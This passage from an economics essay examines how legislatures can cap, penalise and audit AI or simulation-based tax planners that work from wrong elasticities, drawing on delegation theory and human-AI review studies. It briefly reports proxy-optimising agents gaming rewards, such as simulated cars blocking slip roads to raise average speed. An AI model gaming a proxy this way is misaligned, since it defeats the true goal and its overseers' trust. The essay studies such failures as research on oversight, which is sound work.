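In both rows, capping the separate rates raises more revenue than forcing the groups to share a rate. With the cap in place, a common rate makes almost no difference if B's elasticity is 0.5. If B's elasticity is 2, a common rate loses about a quarter of the revenue, because B then pays 70% instead of 33%.

### Delegating to a biased expert

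Economists study such limits as a delegation problem, which Bengt Holmström first analysed in 1977. A principal, such as a legislature, cannot observe the circumstances that determine the best decision. An agent, such as a finance ministry, can observe them but wants a somewhat different decision from the one the legislature would choose. The legislature cannot pay the ministry to behave differently, so it can only choose which decisions to permit.

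Suppose the best tax rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Only the ministry knows the best rate, and it always wants a rate 10 points higher. The legislature's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen rate and the best one. If the legislature lets the ministry choose freely, every rate is 10 points too high and the average loss is 100. If it fixes the rate at 50%, it avoids the bias but wastes the ministry's information, and the average loss is 133. If it lets the ministry choose any rate up to 60%, the average loss falls to 67.

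The ministry reaches this cap whenever the best rate is above 50%. In those cases the best rate averages 60%, so the cap is correct on average. Amador and Bagwell (2013), in *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps*, prove that the same is true of any best cap that binds only some of the time. The agent's average bias at the cap is zero across the cases where it binds.

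The cap falls by one point for each extra point of bias. When the bias reaches 20 points, the cap is 50%, which is also the lowest rate the ministry would ever want, so it has no discretion left. The ministry gets more discretion when its information is more valuable. If the best rate could be anywhere from 20% to 80% and the bias is again 10 points, the cap rises to 70% and binds in a third of cases instead of half.

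Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, show that a single interval of permitted decisions is best when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's, but not in every case. Another argument for intervals applies even if the legislature does not know how the ministry ranks its second-best options. Suppose the law permits rates up to 40% and from 60% upwards, and the ministry wants 50%. It might pick either 40% or 60%. The legislature's welfare falls on both sides of its own best rate, so at least one of these is no better for it than 50%, and in the worst case the ministry picks that one. Permitting the rates in between therefore never lowers the legislature's worst-case welfare. Alonso, Gan and Hu (2026), in *Robust Delegation*, prove that an interval always gives the best worst-case result when the decision has one dimension, such as a flat tax rate.

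Trade agreements already limit rates. Members of the World Trade Organization negotiate maximum tariffs rather than exact ones, and many charge less than their maximum. In Amador and Bagwell's model, a government charges the maximum only when its domestic industries press hard for protection.

### A wrong model in place of a bias

For a planner with a wrong elasticity, the equivalent of the ministry's bias is the difference between the rate it chooses and the rate it would choose with the true elasticity. This difference varies with the true elasticity, even if a simulation always produces one fifth of the true value. In that case, the planner's revenue-maximising rate is 7 points too high when the true elasticity is 0.1, 24 points when it is 0.5 and 38 points when it is 2.

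Such a planner still has useful information, because it sets lower rates for populations that respond more to taxes. But if programmers have fixed the simulated elasticity at 0.1 through an effort exponent, the planner chooses 91% whatever the true elasticity is. Under the delegation argument, there is then no reason to leave the planner any discretion, and a cap below 91% becomes the tax rate.

A cap should still be right on average when it binds. Suppose that when the simulation gives an elasticity of 0.1, the true value is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1. With equal untaxed incomes, the best cap is the 78% rate that maximised expected revenue in the earlier two-case example. It raises expected revenue only from 0.40 to 0.42, so it serves mainly as insurance against the bad case, a true elasticity of 1, where it doubles revenue from 0.08 to 0.17. A 70% cap raises almost as much on average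 and 0.21 in the bad case.

The error can also change sign. Suppose true elasticities range from 0.3 to 0.7 across populations, but simulated ones range from 0.1 to 2. The planner then sets rates from 91% down to 33% when they should run from 77% to 59%, so rates are too high for the least responsive populations and too low for the most responsive. *Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026) analyses an agent who overreacts to circumstances in this way. When the principal does not know how likely different circumstances are, the best rule leaves the agent free near the point where both sides agree. Further away it restrains the agent with lotteries over decisions, and at the extremes it ignores differences in what the agent reports. A cap and a floor together approximate this rule without lotteries.

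A planner with the right goal but the wrong elasticity would choose the right rate once it had the correct one, so a government can spend money on measuring the elasticity instead of relying on limits alone. A biased ministry would still want a higher tax even with perfect data.

### Staying close to the existing policy

Instead of setting a fixed cap, a government can penalise the planner for moving away from current policy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, calculate how large the penalty should be. They study AI systems that maximise a proxy for the true goal, as a planner does when it maximises simulated welfare. They assume that the two scores have a positive correlation r in the situations that arise under an existing base policy, and they prove that

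true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of each score under that policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the new policy changes the frequency of each situation. It is the ratio of new to old frequency, averaged over the situations that the new policy produces, minus 1. The planner should therefore maximise its proxy score minus a penalty proportional to √χ². The penalty is smaller when the correlation is stronger.

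The theorem applies only if every situation under the new policy sometimes occurred under the old one. If a country has always taxed everybody at 30%, the theorem does not cover even a 31% tax.

Suppose that rates vary between regions for reasons unrelated to local conditions, and are normally distributed with a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of three percentage points. Suppose also that the simulated score rises linearly with the rate. If the government raises every region's rate by d standard deviations, the proxy gain is d and χ² is exp(d²) − 1. Substituting these values into the formula gives a limit on the size of the change.

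| Correlation between simulated and real scores | Increase with the largest guaranteed gain | Increase at which the guarantee disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 points | 2.2 points |
| 0.8 | 2.5 points | 4.0 points |
| 0.95 | 3.8 points | 5.7 points |

Even a simulation that tracks reality closely justifies moving the average rate by only a few points, far less than the jump from 30% to 91%. The government has to measure the correlation again before the next change. Without new measurements, a step limit only delays the error. For example, the LLM Economist's planner can move a rate by at most 20 points per step, but it could still reach an extreme rate after a few rounds because it tests every step on the same simulated workers.

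Laidlaw and colleagues tested such penalties in several simulated tasks. In one, self-driving cars received a reward for raising the average speed of traffic, although the true goal was shorter journeys. Without a penalty, they blocked the slip roads so that cars already on the motorway could go faster. The table gives true scores with the best type and strength of penalty for each task. Higher scores are better.

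| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, best penalty | Trained on the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |

The penalty prevented the collapse in all three tasks. It achieved more than four fifths of the possible improvement in the first two but only about a fifth in the pandemic task, the closest of the three to public policy. These figures overstate what a government could achieve, since it could not use the true score to pick the best penalty. The gain that the theorem guarantees may be zero.

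The penalties worked better when they applied to the situations a policy produced instead of its actions. In the glucose task, a slightly lower dose of insulin at each step eventually led to very different glucose levels. Small changes in taxes and subsidies can also have large effects when they cross a threshold. Northern Ireland's heating subsidy completely changed owners' incentives once it exceeded the price of fuel, although the increase was only 1.4p per kWh. A limit on the percentage change in take-home pay is therefore safer than a limit on how many percentage points the tax rate can change. If each step can cut the share people keep by at most a tenth, a 30% tax can rise to 37% in one step, but a 90% tax can rise only to 91%.

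### Learning the rate from real changes

Small real changes also produce the evidence that the simulation lacks. Suppose a government raises the tax from 30% to 35% for a randomly chosen group. Average earnings fall from $50,000 to about $49,600 if the elasticity is 0.1, or to $48,200 if it is 0.5. If individual earnings have a standard deviation of $40,000, comparing two groups of 25,000 people gives a standard error of about $360, which is small enough to distinguish these cases. The trial would reveal the mistake in the opening example before the government taxed anyone at 91%.

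Cesa-Bianchi, Colomboni and Kasy (2024), in *Adaptive Maximization of Social Welfare*, work out how well a government can do if it keeps adjusting a rate in this way. In their basic model, people arrive one at a time and decide whether to buy a taxed good. The most they would pay varies from person to person between 0 and 1, but the government sees only whether each person buys at the current tax. Welfare is the tax revenue plus a weighted sum of buyers' gains.

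Regret is the total welfare lost compared with the best constant tax. Under the algorithm, worst-case regret after T people grows roughly in proportion to T^(2/3), and no algorithm can make it grow more slowly. The average loss per person therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many people. The upper bound on regret is approximately 6(log T)^(1/3)T^(2/3). If the largest possible loss per person is 1, the bound is about 0.14 per person for a million people. For a thousand people it exceeds 1 per person and so guarantees nothing, although the algorithm may do much better than its worst case.

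Learning is slow because the government has to try rates it already knows are bad. Buyers' gains depend on how many people would buy at each higher price, so comparing a low tax with a high one requires data on the taxes in between. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues construct a case in which either the lowest or the highest of four taxes could be best, and the government can find out which only by trying the two poor ones in the middle. A government that wants only revenue can observe its success directly. If it also chooses from a short menu of rates, its regret grows only as T^(1/2).

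The same improvement is possible for welfare if people's maximum prices follow a stable distribution and the welfare curve is concave, meaning that it never bends upwards. The algorithm then keeps an interval of rates that probably contains the best one, and tests a low, a middle and a high rate within it. Once there is enough evidence that welfare is still rising between two of these rates, it discards everything below the lowest rate tested. It does the reverse when welfare is falling. The ends of the interval act as a floor and a cap that tighten with evidence from real behaviour. Revenue from a flat tax is concave if everyone has the same constant elasticity of 1 or less, but the revenue curve for the earlier population with elasticities of 0.1 and 5 had two peaks, and this kind of search could discard the higher one.

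In the model, each person decides once and the government sees the result immediately. Careers adjust slowly to an income tax, so a short trial can understate the response. A trial can also overstate the lasting response if people who expect a temporary tax rise bring income forward, much as businesses rushed to join the heating scheme before its tariff fell. Random rates also tax people in identical circumstances differently, which many voters would consider unfair.

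These problems are smaller for some subsidies. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues suggest applying their method to subsidies for mosquito nets, college and electricity connections, where researchers already run field experiments with different prices or amounts of aid. The formulas would need an extra term for benefits to other people, such as the reduced spread of malaria.

### Does the cap require the same knowledge?

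One objection to capping the rate is that whoever sets the cap needs to know the elasticity, and a government that knew it could correct the simulation instead. The objection has some force, because a planner that would otherwise set a 91% rate will set 70% under a 70% cap, so whoever chose the cap has in effect chosen the rate.

But setting the cap requires less precise knowledge of the elasticity than setting the rate does. A 70% tax raises more than a 91% tax whenever the true elasticity is above about 0.22. A legislature confident that the elasticity is above that level can set the cap at 70% without knowing whether it is 0.3 or 3. If the legislature is mistaken, the cap reduces revenue by at most 23% compared with the 91% tax, and the loss is that large only if people do not respond to tax at all.

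*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) solves the delegation problem for a legislature that cannot say how likely different circumstances are, by minimising the largest possible loss. In the ministry example, no fixed set of permitted rates does better by this measure than free choice between 30% and 70%, as long as the bias is at most 20 points. With a larger bias, the legislature should fix the rate at 50%. When the bias is 10 points, a 60% cap has the same largest possible loss as free choice, so the case for that cap depended on knowing that all the possible best rates were equally likely.

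Random limits can improve on this. With a bias of 20 points, the legislature could impose a 40% rate with probability one third and otherwise let the ministry choose between 50% and 70%. This lowers the largest expected loss from 400 to 300. He and colleagues prove that the best random rule for a given bias remains best if the legislature knows only that the bias is no larger than that. However, few legislatures would set the limits of a tax at random.

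Some caps can be set without estimating an elasticity. In the tree example, the government can cap the subsidy at the flood benefit of $10 per tree. The planner that wanted to pay $66 per tree to reach its target then gets 2,000 trees for $20,000 instead of 7,600 for $501,000. If farmers respond as weakly as assumed in the simulation, the programme misses its target of 1,500 trees, but the missing trees would not have been worth their cost. For the heating subsidy, a cap just below the price of fuel would have removed the profit from wasted heat, regardless of how owners responded.

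An income tax has no such natural limit. A cap gives little protection if the designer derives it from the same simulation. The earlier test of elasticities from 0.05 to 0.15 led to a rate of 87%, and a tax capped at that rate would raise only 0.11 there if the true elasticity were 1.

The government could instead cap the tax rate at the highest level for which it has records. This requires no estimate of behaviour, but it can be expensive. If the records in the opening example end at 35%, the cap holds the grant to about $16,900, which is $6,100 below the maximum and nearly as large a loss as the $6,600 from the uncapped 91% tax. Raising the cap in small steps and checking actual revenue after each one reduces this loss. With five-point steps and accurate measurements, the government would see the grant rise until 65% and fall slightly at 70%. It could then return to 65%, where the grant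 is within about $20 of its maximum.

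## Is a badly set simple rule easier to spot?

A badly set flat tax is easy to spot when the rate is extreme, because a reviewer can calculate from the rate how weakly the planner must have expected people to respond. A moderate rate is much harder to judge, because it may come from a wrong elasticity or an unusual preference for redistribution, and the reviewer has to examine the simulator to find out which.

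### Working backwards from the rate

The formula for the best flat rate, t = (1 − g)/(1 − g + e), links the rate t, the elasticity e and the income-weighted average welfare weight g. A reviewer who knows the rate and g can rearrange it to find the elasticity the planner used:

e = (1 − g)(1 − t)/t.

If the planner gives taxpayers no weight and sets a flat 91% tax, the implied elasticity is 0.1. A reviewer can work this out without access to the program or its simulated workers. A seven-bracket schedule takes more work because the reviewer also needs the income distribution and a welfare weight for each part of it.

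A reviewer who does not know g can still use a high tax rate t to limit what elasticity the planner could have assumed. If g is not negative, that elasticity was at most (1 − t)/t, which is 0.25 for an 80% tax. If the true elasticity is e, a rate above 1/(1 + e) is too high for any non-negative welfare weights, since a cut would raise revenue and leave taxpayers better off. A legislature that is confident the elasticity is at least 0.25 can therefore reject any flat rate above 80% without agreeing on how much to redistribute.

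The same method works for a subsidy with an uptake target. In the tree example, the government wants 50% more trees and the base price is $10, so the planner must have assumed an elasticity of ln(1.5)/ln(1 + s/10), where s is the subsidy and ln is the natural logarithm. A $66 subsidy implies an elasticity of 0.2. Because the target and the price are public, the calculation needs no welfare weight.

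This test catches only rates that are too high. If g is close to 1, the best flat rate is close to zero at any positive elasticity, so even a very low rate is optimal under some set of welfare weights. The test therefore can't distinguish a planner that greatly overestimates people's response from one that cares little about redistribution.

A cap on the rate also weakens the test. If a 70% cap limits the rate set by a revenue-maximising planner with a simulated elasticity of 0.1, applying the formula to the capped rate gives an elasticity of 0.43, which looks unremarkable and hides the fault in the simulator. From a rate at the cap, the reviewer can conclude only that the simulated elasticity was 0.43 or lower.

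### One rate, two unknowns

Suppose the true elasticity is 0.5 and the government's g is 0.6, so the best flat rate is 44%. A planner who uses a simulated elasticity of 0.25 sets the rate at 62%. A reviewer who knows the true elasticity, but not the government's g, can solve the formula for g and get 0.2. To that reviewer, 62% looks like the correct choice of a government that values redistribution more.

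In general, if ê is the simulated elasticity, the apparent weight g′ satisfies

1 − g′ = (e/ê)(1 − g).

Halving the simulated elasticity doubles the distance between the apparent weight and 1. The next table applies this to the example. Its last column gives the share of the possible welfare gain over having no tax that the government loses by using the wrong rate. This assumes that the elasticity and g are the same at every rate.

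| Simulated elasticity (true value 0.5) | Rate | Apparent g (true value 0.6) | Welfare gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | −1.0 | 107% |
| 0.2 | 67% | 0 | 36% |
| 0.25 | 62% | 0.2 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 0.6 | none |
| 1 | 29% | 0.8 | 14% |
| 2.5 | 14% | 0.92 | 50% |

Only the 80% tax implies a negative weight, and it is worse than having no tax. The 14% tax loses half the possible gain, but the only warning sign a reviewer would see is that it implies a government nearly indifferent to inequality.

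The smallest error the test catches depends on the government's values. The apparent weight turns negative when the simulated elasticity, ê, is less than (1 − g) times the true elasticity, e. If the government cares only about revenue (g = 0), any underestimate produces an impossible rate. If g is 0.6, the simulated elasticity has to be less than 40% of the true one for the test to catch the error, and if g is 0.9, less than 10%.

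Requiring the designer to publish g along with the rate would let the reviewer recover the elasticity exactly. This is harder if the planner adds up people's utilities, because g then changes with the tax. The reviewer would have to calculate g from the simulated incomes at the chosen rate.

### Inferring welfare weights from actual taxes

Economists have used the same reasoning to study real governments. In the inverse-optimum method, they take an existing tax system, assume it is the best one for the government's aims, and calculate the welfare weights that would make it so. Bergstrom and Dodds define the problem for proposed tax schedules as well as actual ones, so the method also covers a planner's draft.

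Bourguignon and Spadaro (2005), in *Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences*, applied the method to single workers in a 1995 French household survey. They calculated each worker's marginal tax rate with a model of the French tax and benefit system, then inferred the weights under elasticities of 0.1 and 0.5. When they counted health insurance contributions as a tax, the weights for about the richest 5% were negative under an elasticity of 0.5, but all the weights were positive under 0.1. The French authorities therefore either believed that people respond weakly to taxes or would have counted a loss to the richest as a benefit in itself.

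Bourguignon and Spadaro also prove that, under mild conditions, every tax system is consistent with non-negative weights if the government's assumed elasticity is low enough. For example, a 99% flat tax is consistent with them if the elasticity is 0.01. An outsider reviewing a tax system this way can therefore call a rate unreasonable only with independent evidence about how people behave.

US federal income taxes imply a much higher weight on the richest 1% than a common assumption in tax research does. Lockwood and Weinzierl (2016), in *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy*, inferred how much weight federal income taxes from 1979 to 2010 gave to an extra dollar for people at different incomes. With an elasticity of 0.3, the richest 1% had a weight above 0.6 in 1990, 2000 and 2010, compared with a population average of 1. With an elasticity of 0.6, their weight was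 still above 0.4 in 2010. If a dollar's value were inversely proportional to a person's consumption, as tax research often assumes, their weight would be about 4% of a median family's.

Lockwood and Weinzierl could not tell whether Americans valued the incomes of the rich more than economists assume, believed that taxes do more harm to incentives, or had a political system that ignored their wishes. Most people surveyed wanted high earners to pay more, which suggests the last explanation, but their answers may have depended on what they had been told. Lockwood and Weinzierl also quote a calculation by Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez for the US top rate of 42.5%. That rate is right if the elasticity is 0.9 and the incomes of the richest are given almost no weight, or if the elasticity is 0.25 and the weight is 0.72.

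The Netherlands comes closer to solving the problem, because an outside body supplies the elasticities. Before each national election, the major parties voluntarily submit detailed tax plans to the non-partisan Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis (CPB), which estimates the economic effects of every plan with the same model. Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman (2017), in *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties*, used the CPB's elasticities to infer the weights behind four parties' plans for the 2002 election. They found little sign that the parties disputed these elasticities, so differences between the plans probably reflect aims rather than beliefs about behaviour.

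As expected, the left-wing parties gave slightly more weight to the poor and slightly less to the rich than the right-wing parties did. All the plans implied slightly negative weights at the top. In an earlier version of the study, Zoutman, Jacobs and Jongen (2016) explain that every party had set its top rate above the revenue-maximising one. The plans therefore failed the test described above, but this does not prove the rates were mistakes, because the negative weights disappear if the elasticity for high earners is somewhat lower than the CPB's figure.

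The Dutch plans had another oddity, whatever the elasticity: in all of them, the weights rose from the poor to people on middle incomes, while most theories of redistribution imply that weights should fall as income rises. A reviewer could find this only because the plans taxed different incomes at different rates. A flat tax yields a single average weight, which has no pattern to check, so the simpler rule is harder to review in this respect.

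A planner could also take its welfare weights from the existing tax system. Hendren (2020) estimates weights that make the current US schedule optimal by construction. If the existing tax is a flat 30% and an economist assumes an elasticity of 0.5, the implied g is 0.79. A planner that combines this weight with a simulated elasticity of 0.1 will recommend a 68% tax, although neither the government's values nor people's behaviour has changed. If the planner instead infers the weight using its own elasticity of 0.1, the errors cancel and it recommends 30%. It would recommend 30% with any other elasticity too, so agreement with current policy doesn't show that the simulator is right.

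### Choosing a simulator to get a rate

A strategic designer can use the formula before the reviewer does, to find the elasticity that gives the rate they want. For a declared g and a desired rate t, the simulated population needs an elasticity of (1 − g)(1 − t)/t. If g is 0.6, this is 1.6 for a 20% tax, 0.4 for a 50% tax and 0.1 for an 80% tax. Where a single setting fixes the elasticity, as the effort exponent does in the AI Economist's one-step economy, the designer only has to change that setting.

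Piketty and Saez put most published estimates of the elasticity between 0.1 and 0.4. With g at 0.6, a designer can therefore obtain any rate from 50% to 80% and cite respectable research for the elasticity used. A reviewer who asks only whether the elasticity is plausible will approve all of these rates.

The reviewer therefore has to examine the simulator as well as the rule. The reviewer could repeat the flat-tax regression from the AI Economist on the simulated population and compare the result with evidence from real people. The test should extend to the proposed rate, because a designer who expects a test between 30% and 35% could make the simulated people respond realistically in that range but too weakly at higher rates.

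A flat tax is easier to check. Its revenue depends only on total earnings at each rate, so a single curve of earnings against the tax rate shows nearly everything about the simulator that matters for choosing the rate. To check a seven-bracket schedule, the reviewer would also need to know how people in each bracket respond to changes in their own and neighbouring rates.

The curve does not show how many simulators the designer tried before choosing one. A government can limit the designer's freedom to choose by having an independent body set the elasticity before anyone calculates a tax rate, much as the CPB does for Dutch parties. That body could still get the elasticity wrong, but it could not adjust its estimate to suit the designer's preferred tax.

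### Do people notice errors in transparent models?

These checks work only if someone makes them. The Northern Ireland heating subsidy was a single published rate, but officials took more than two years after the launch to notice that it exceeded the price of fuel.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people find errors more easily when they can see how a model works. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. In the main design, the model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and participants either saw its formula or did not. The predictions were the same in every version, so only the presentation could cause a difference.

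The two-fact model was simple enough to work out by hand. It added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted a constant. Participants who saw this formula were the best at guessing its predictions. But they were no more likely than other participants to follow those predictions for ordinary apartments, although following them more closely would have made their own estimates more accurate.

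The researchers then showed participants an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who could not. The result was the same in a second experiment, which used prices closer to the US average. In a third, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared.

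The fourth experiment tested whether the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd layout. Some participants saw a message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, participants who saw the formula again corrected the error less than those who did not. With the message, both groups made larger corrections and did not differ significantly.

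These results apply only loosely to reviewing a tax. The participants were members of the public who earned between $1 and $2.50 for judging a series of apartments, whereas a finance ministry's economists might spend weeks on one rate. A flat tax also has fewer numbers to distract a reviewer. The error participants faced was in one unusual case, not in the formula's overall level.

The researchers' own work suggests that transparency helps experts. They could see that the model put a high value on bathrooms, so they knew that an apartment with too many would expose its weakness. They write that finding such a case would have been harder with a hidden formula. A visible rule seems to help people looking for faults more than people merely using it. For a tax, the equivalent of the warning message would be the implied elasticity printed beside the proposed rate.

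Studies of experts have had mixed results. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which factory workers and radiologists saw an AI system's scores for images, either alone or with a heatmap of the areas that influenced each score. Factory workers with heatmaps overruled 96.9% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% for those without. Radiologists with heatmaps overruled fewer wrong predictions than those without (50.8% compared with 57.7%), although the heatmaps improved their overall accuracy. The factory workers also had a picture of a faultless product to compare with each image. A tax reviewer has nothing similar to compare a rule with unless someone has measured the elasticity of real people.

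More recent experiments do not establish that transparency alone helps people find errors. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people who saw how a model worked were not significantly more accurate than people who saw only a black box. In one task in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), adding an explanation to an AI prediction made people more confident but no more accurate. Across that paper's three studies, how often people recovered from AI errors depended on the task and the type of support.

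People also tend to accept wrong answers once they have seen them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Seeing the model's leading answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When the model was wrong, the change was 5.3 points and not statistically significant, and people adopted its wrong answer more often than not. A reviewer who sees a planner's 62% before deciding what the rate should be may be influenced in the same way.

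Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, came closest to asking people to audit a flawed but transparent model. They deliberately trained a model of bike rentals on too little data, showed 42 participants how each factor affected its predictions, and warned them that it was imperfect. After 16 practice cases with feedback, the participants' predictions were off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model.

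But when Kruschel and colleagues asked where the model went wrong, participants chose the right range of values only 33% of the time, while guessing would have been right 17% of the time. They could improve on the model's answers without knowing exactly what was wrong with it. The experiment is preliminary and had no comparison group from whom the model was hidden, so the improvement may have come from the warning, the practice or common sense about cycling. Tax reviewers rarely get such practice, because they cannot see the results of 16 earlier taxes before judging the next one.

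### Simple rules or targeted audits?

A government could instead allow a complicated rule and audit the part it is worried about. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) compares this approach with requiring fully transparent rules. In its example, a regulator oversees a lender that scores loan applicants and has somewhat different aims from the regulator's. The regulator cannot understand the whole scoring formula, but it can see a simple summary of how scores vary with a few facts about applicants. It can either make the lender use only those facts or allow any formula whose summary meets its requirements.

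Let f be the score the lender would choose for each applicant and p the score the regulator would prefer. Let b·x be a weighted sum of the few facts x that the regulator can follow, with weights b. If both sides measure losses by squared error, the audited complex formula is better for the regulator when

min E[(f − p − b·x)²] < min E[(p − b·x)²],

where E is the average over applicants and each side uses the weights b that make it smallest. The left side is the disagreement that the audit misses. The right side is the accuracy that the regulator gives up by insisting on a simple rule. Complexity is therefore worth allowing if the disagreement is easier to describe than the ideal rule itself.

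The same calculation applies to taxes. Suppose a planner sets rates for four groups of equal size, and the reviewer can either impose one flat rate or let the planner vary the rates around an average that the reviewer fixes. The table shows the average squared distance between each resulting set of rates and the best rates.

| Best rates | Planner's rates | Error with the best flat rate | Error with a fixed average |
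|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 60%, 30%, 50% | 35%, 75%, 45%, 65% | 250 | 0 |
| 45%, 50%, 55%, 50% | 65%, 30%, 65%, 40% | 12.5 | 250 |

In the first row, the planner sets every rate 15 points too high. The reviewer can correct this by lowering the average from 55% to 40%, while a flat tax would remove useful differences between the groups' rates. In the second row, the planner's average is right but the individual rates are wrong in different directions, so the reviewer finds nothing in the audit. The best rates are also nearly equal, so a flat tax would do little harm.

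Blattner and colleagues tested the idea on about 300,000 US credit files. The lender's complex formula used 518 variables to predict whether people would repay a new credit card, while the simple rule used five. The regulator wanted accurate scores, but also a smaller difference between the scores of ethnic minorities and other applicants. The next table shows the gap in approval rates between the two groups when the lender approves everyone with a predicted repayment chance of at least 85%.

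| Scoring rule | Approval gap | Prediction error (mean squared) |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no audit | 4.5 points | 0.093 |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.8 points | 0.110 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.0 points | 0.114 |
| Complex, general audit | 0.9 points | 0.103 |
| Complex, targeted audit | 0.04 points | 0.103 |

The general audit covered the five variables that best summarised repayment, while the targeted audit covered the five most closely related to minority status, where the lender and the regulator disagreed. The targeted audit almost eliminated the gap, and its predictions were more accurate than those of either simple rule. A targeted audit also did better than the simple rules in a second test, in which the regulator cared about losses during a recession.

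The evidence for complex rules is strong in this setting, but it depends on conditions that a tax planner may not meet. The regulator in the model knows how likely each type of applicant is to repay and where its aims differ from the lender's. The lender's formula also comes from records of real repayments. A government that reviews a simulated tax may not know the true elasticity, and without it cannot say what average rate to require in the four-group example.

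Complexity also has to bring a large enough benefit. Using hundreds of variables made the credit scores clearly more accurate. In the earlier revenue example, however, separate tax rates for the two groups raised only 2% or 3% more than a common rate, even with a perfect model. When the gain is that small, a simple rule can be the better choice even if an audit would catch most errors in the complex one.

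Blattner and colleagues analyse audits of a finished formula, but say that regulators may also need to examine the data and procedures that produced it. For a simulated tax, these include the population on which the planner tested it. If every simulated worker responds too weakly by the same factor, a reviewer can find the error by measuring one elasticity, whether the planner proposes one rate or seven. If the errors differ between groups, the average response may look right while the separate rates are badly wrong, so the reviewer has less to check with a flat tax.
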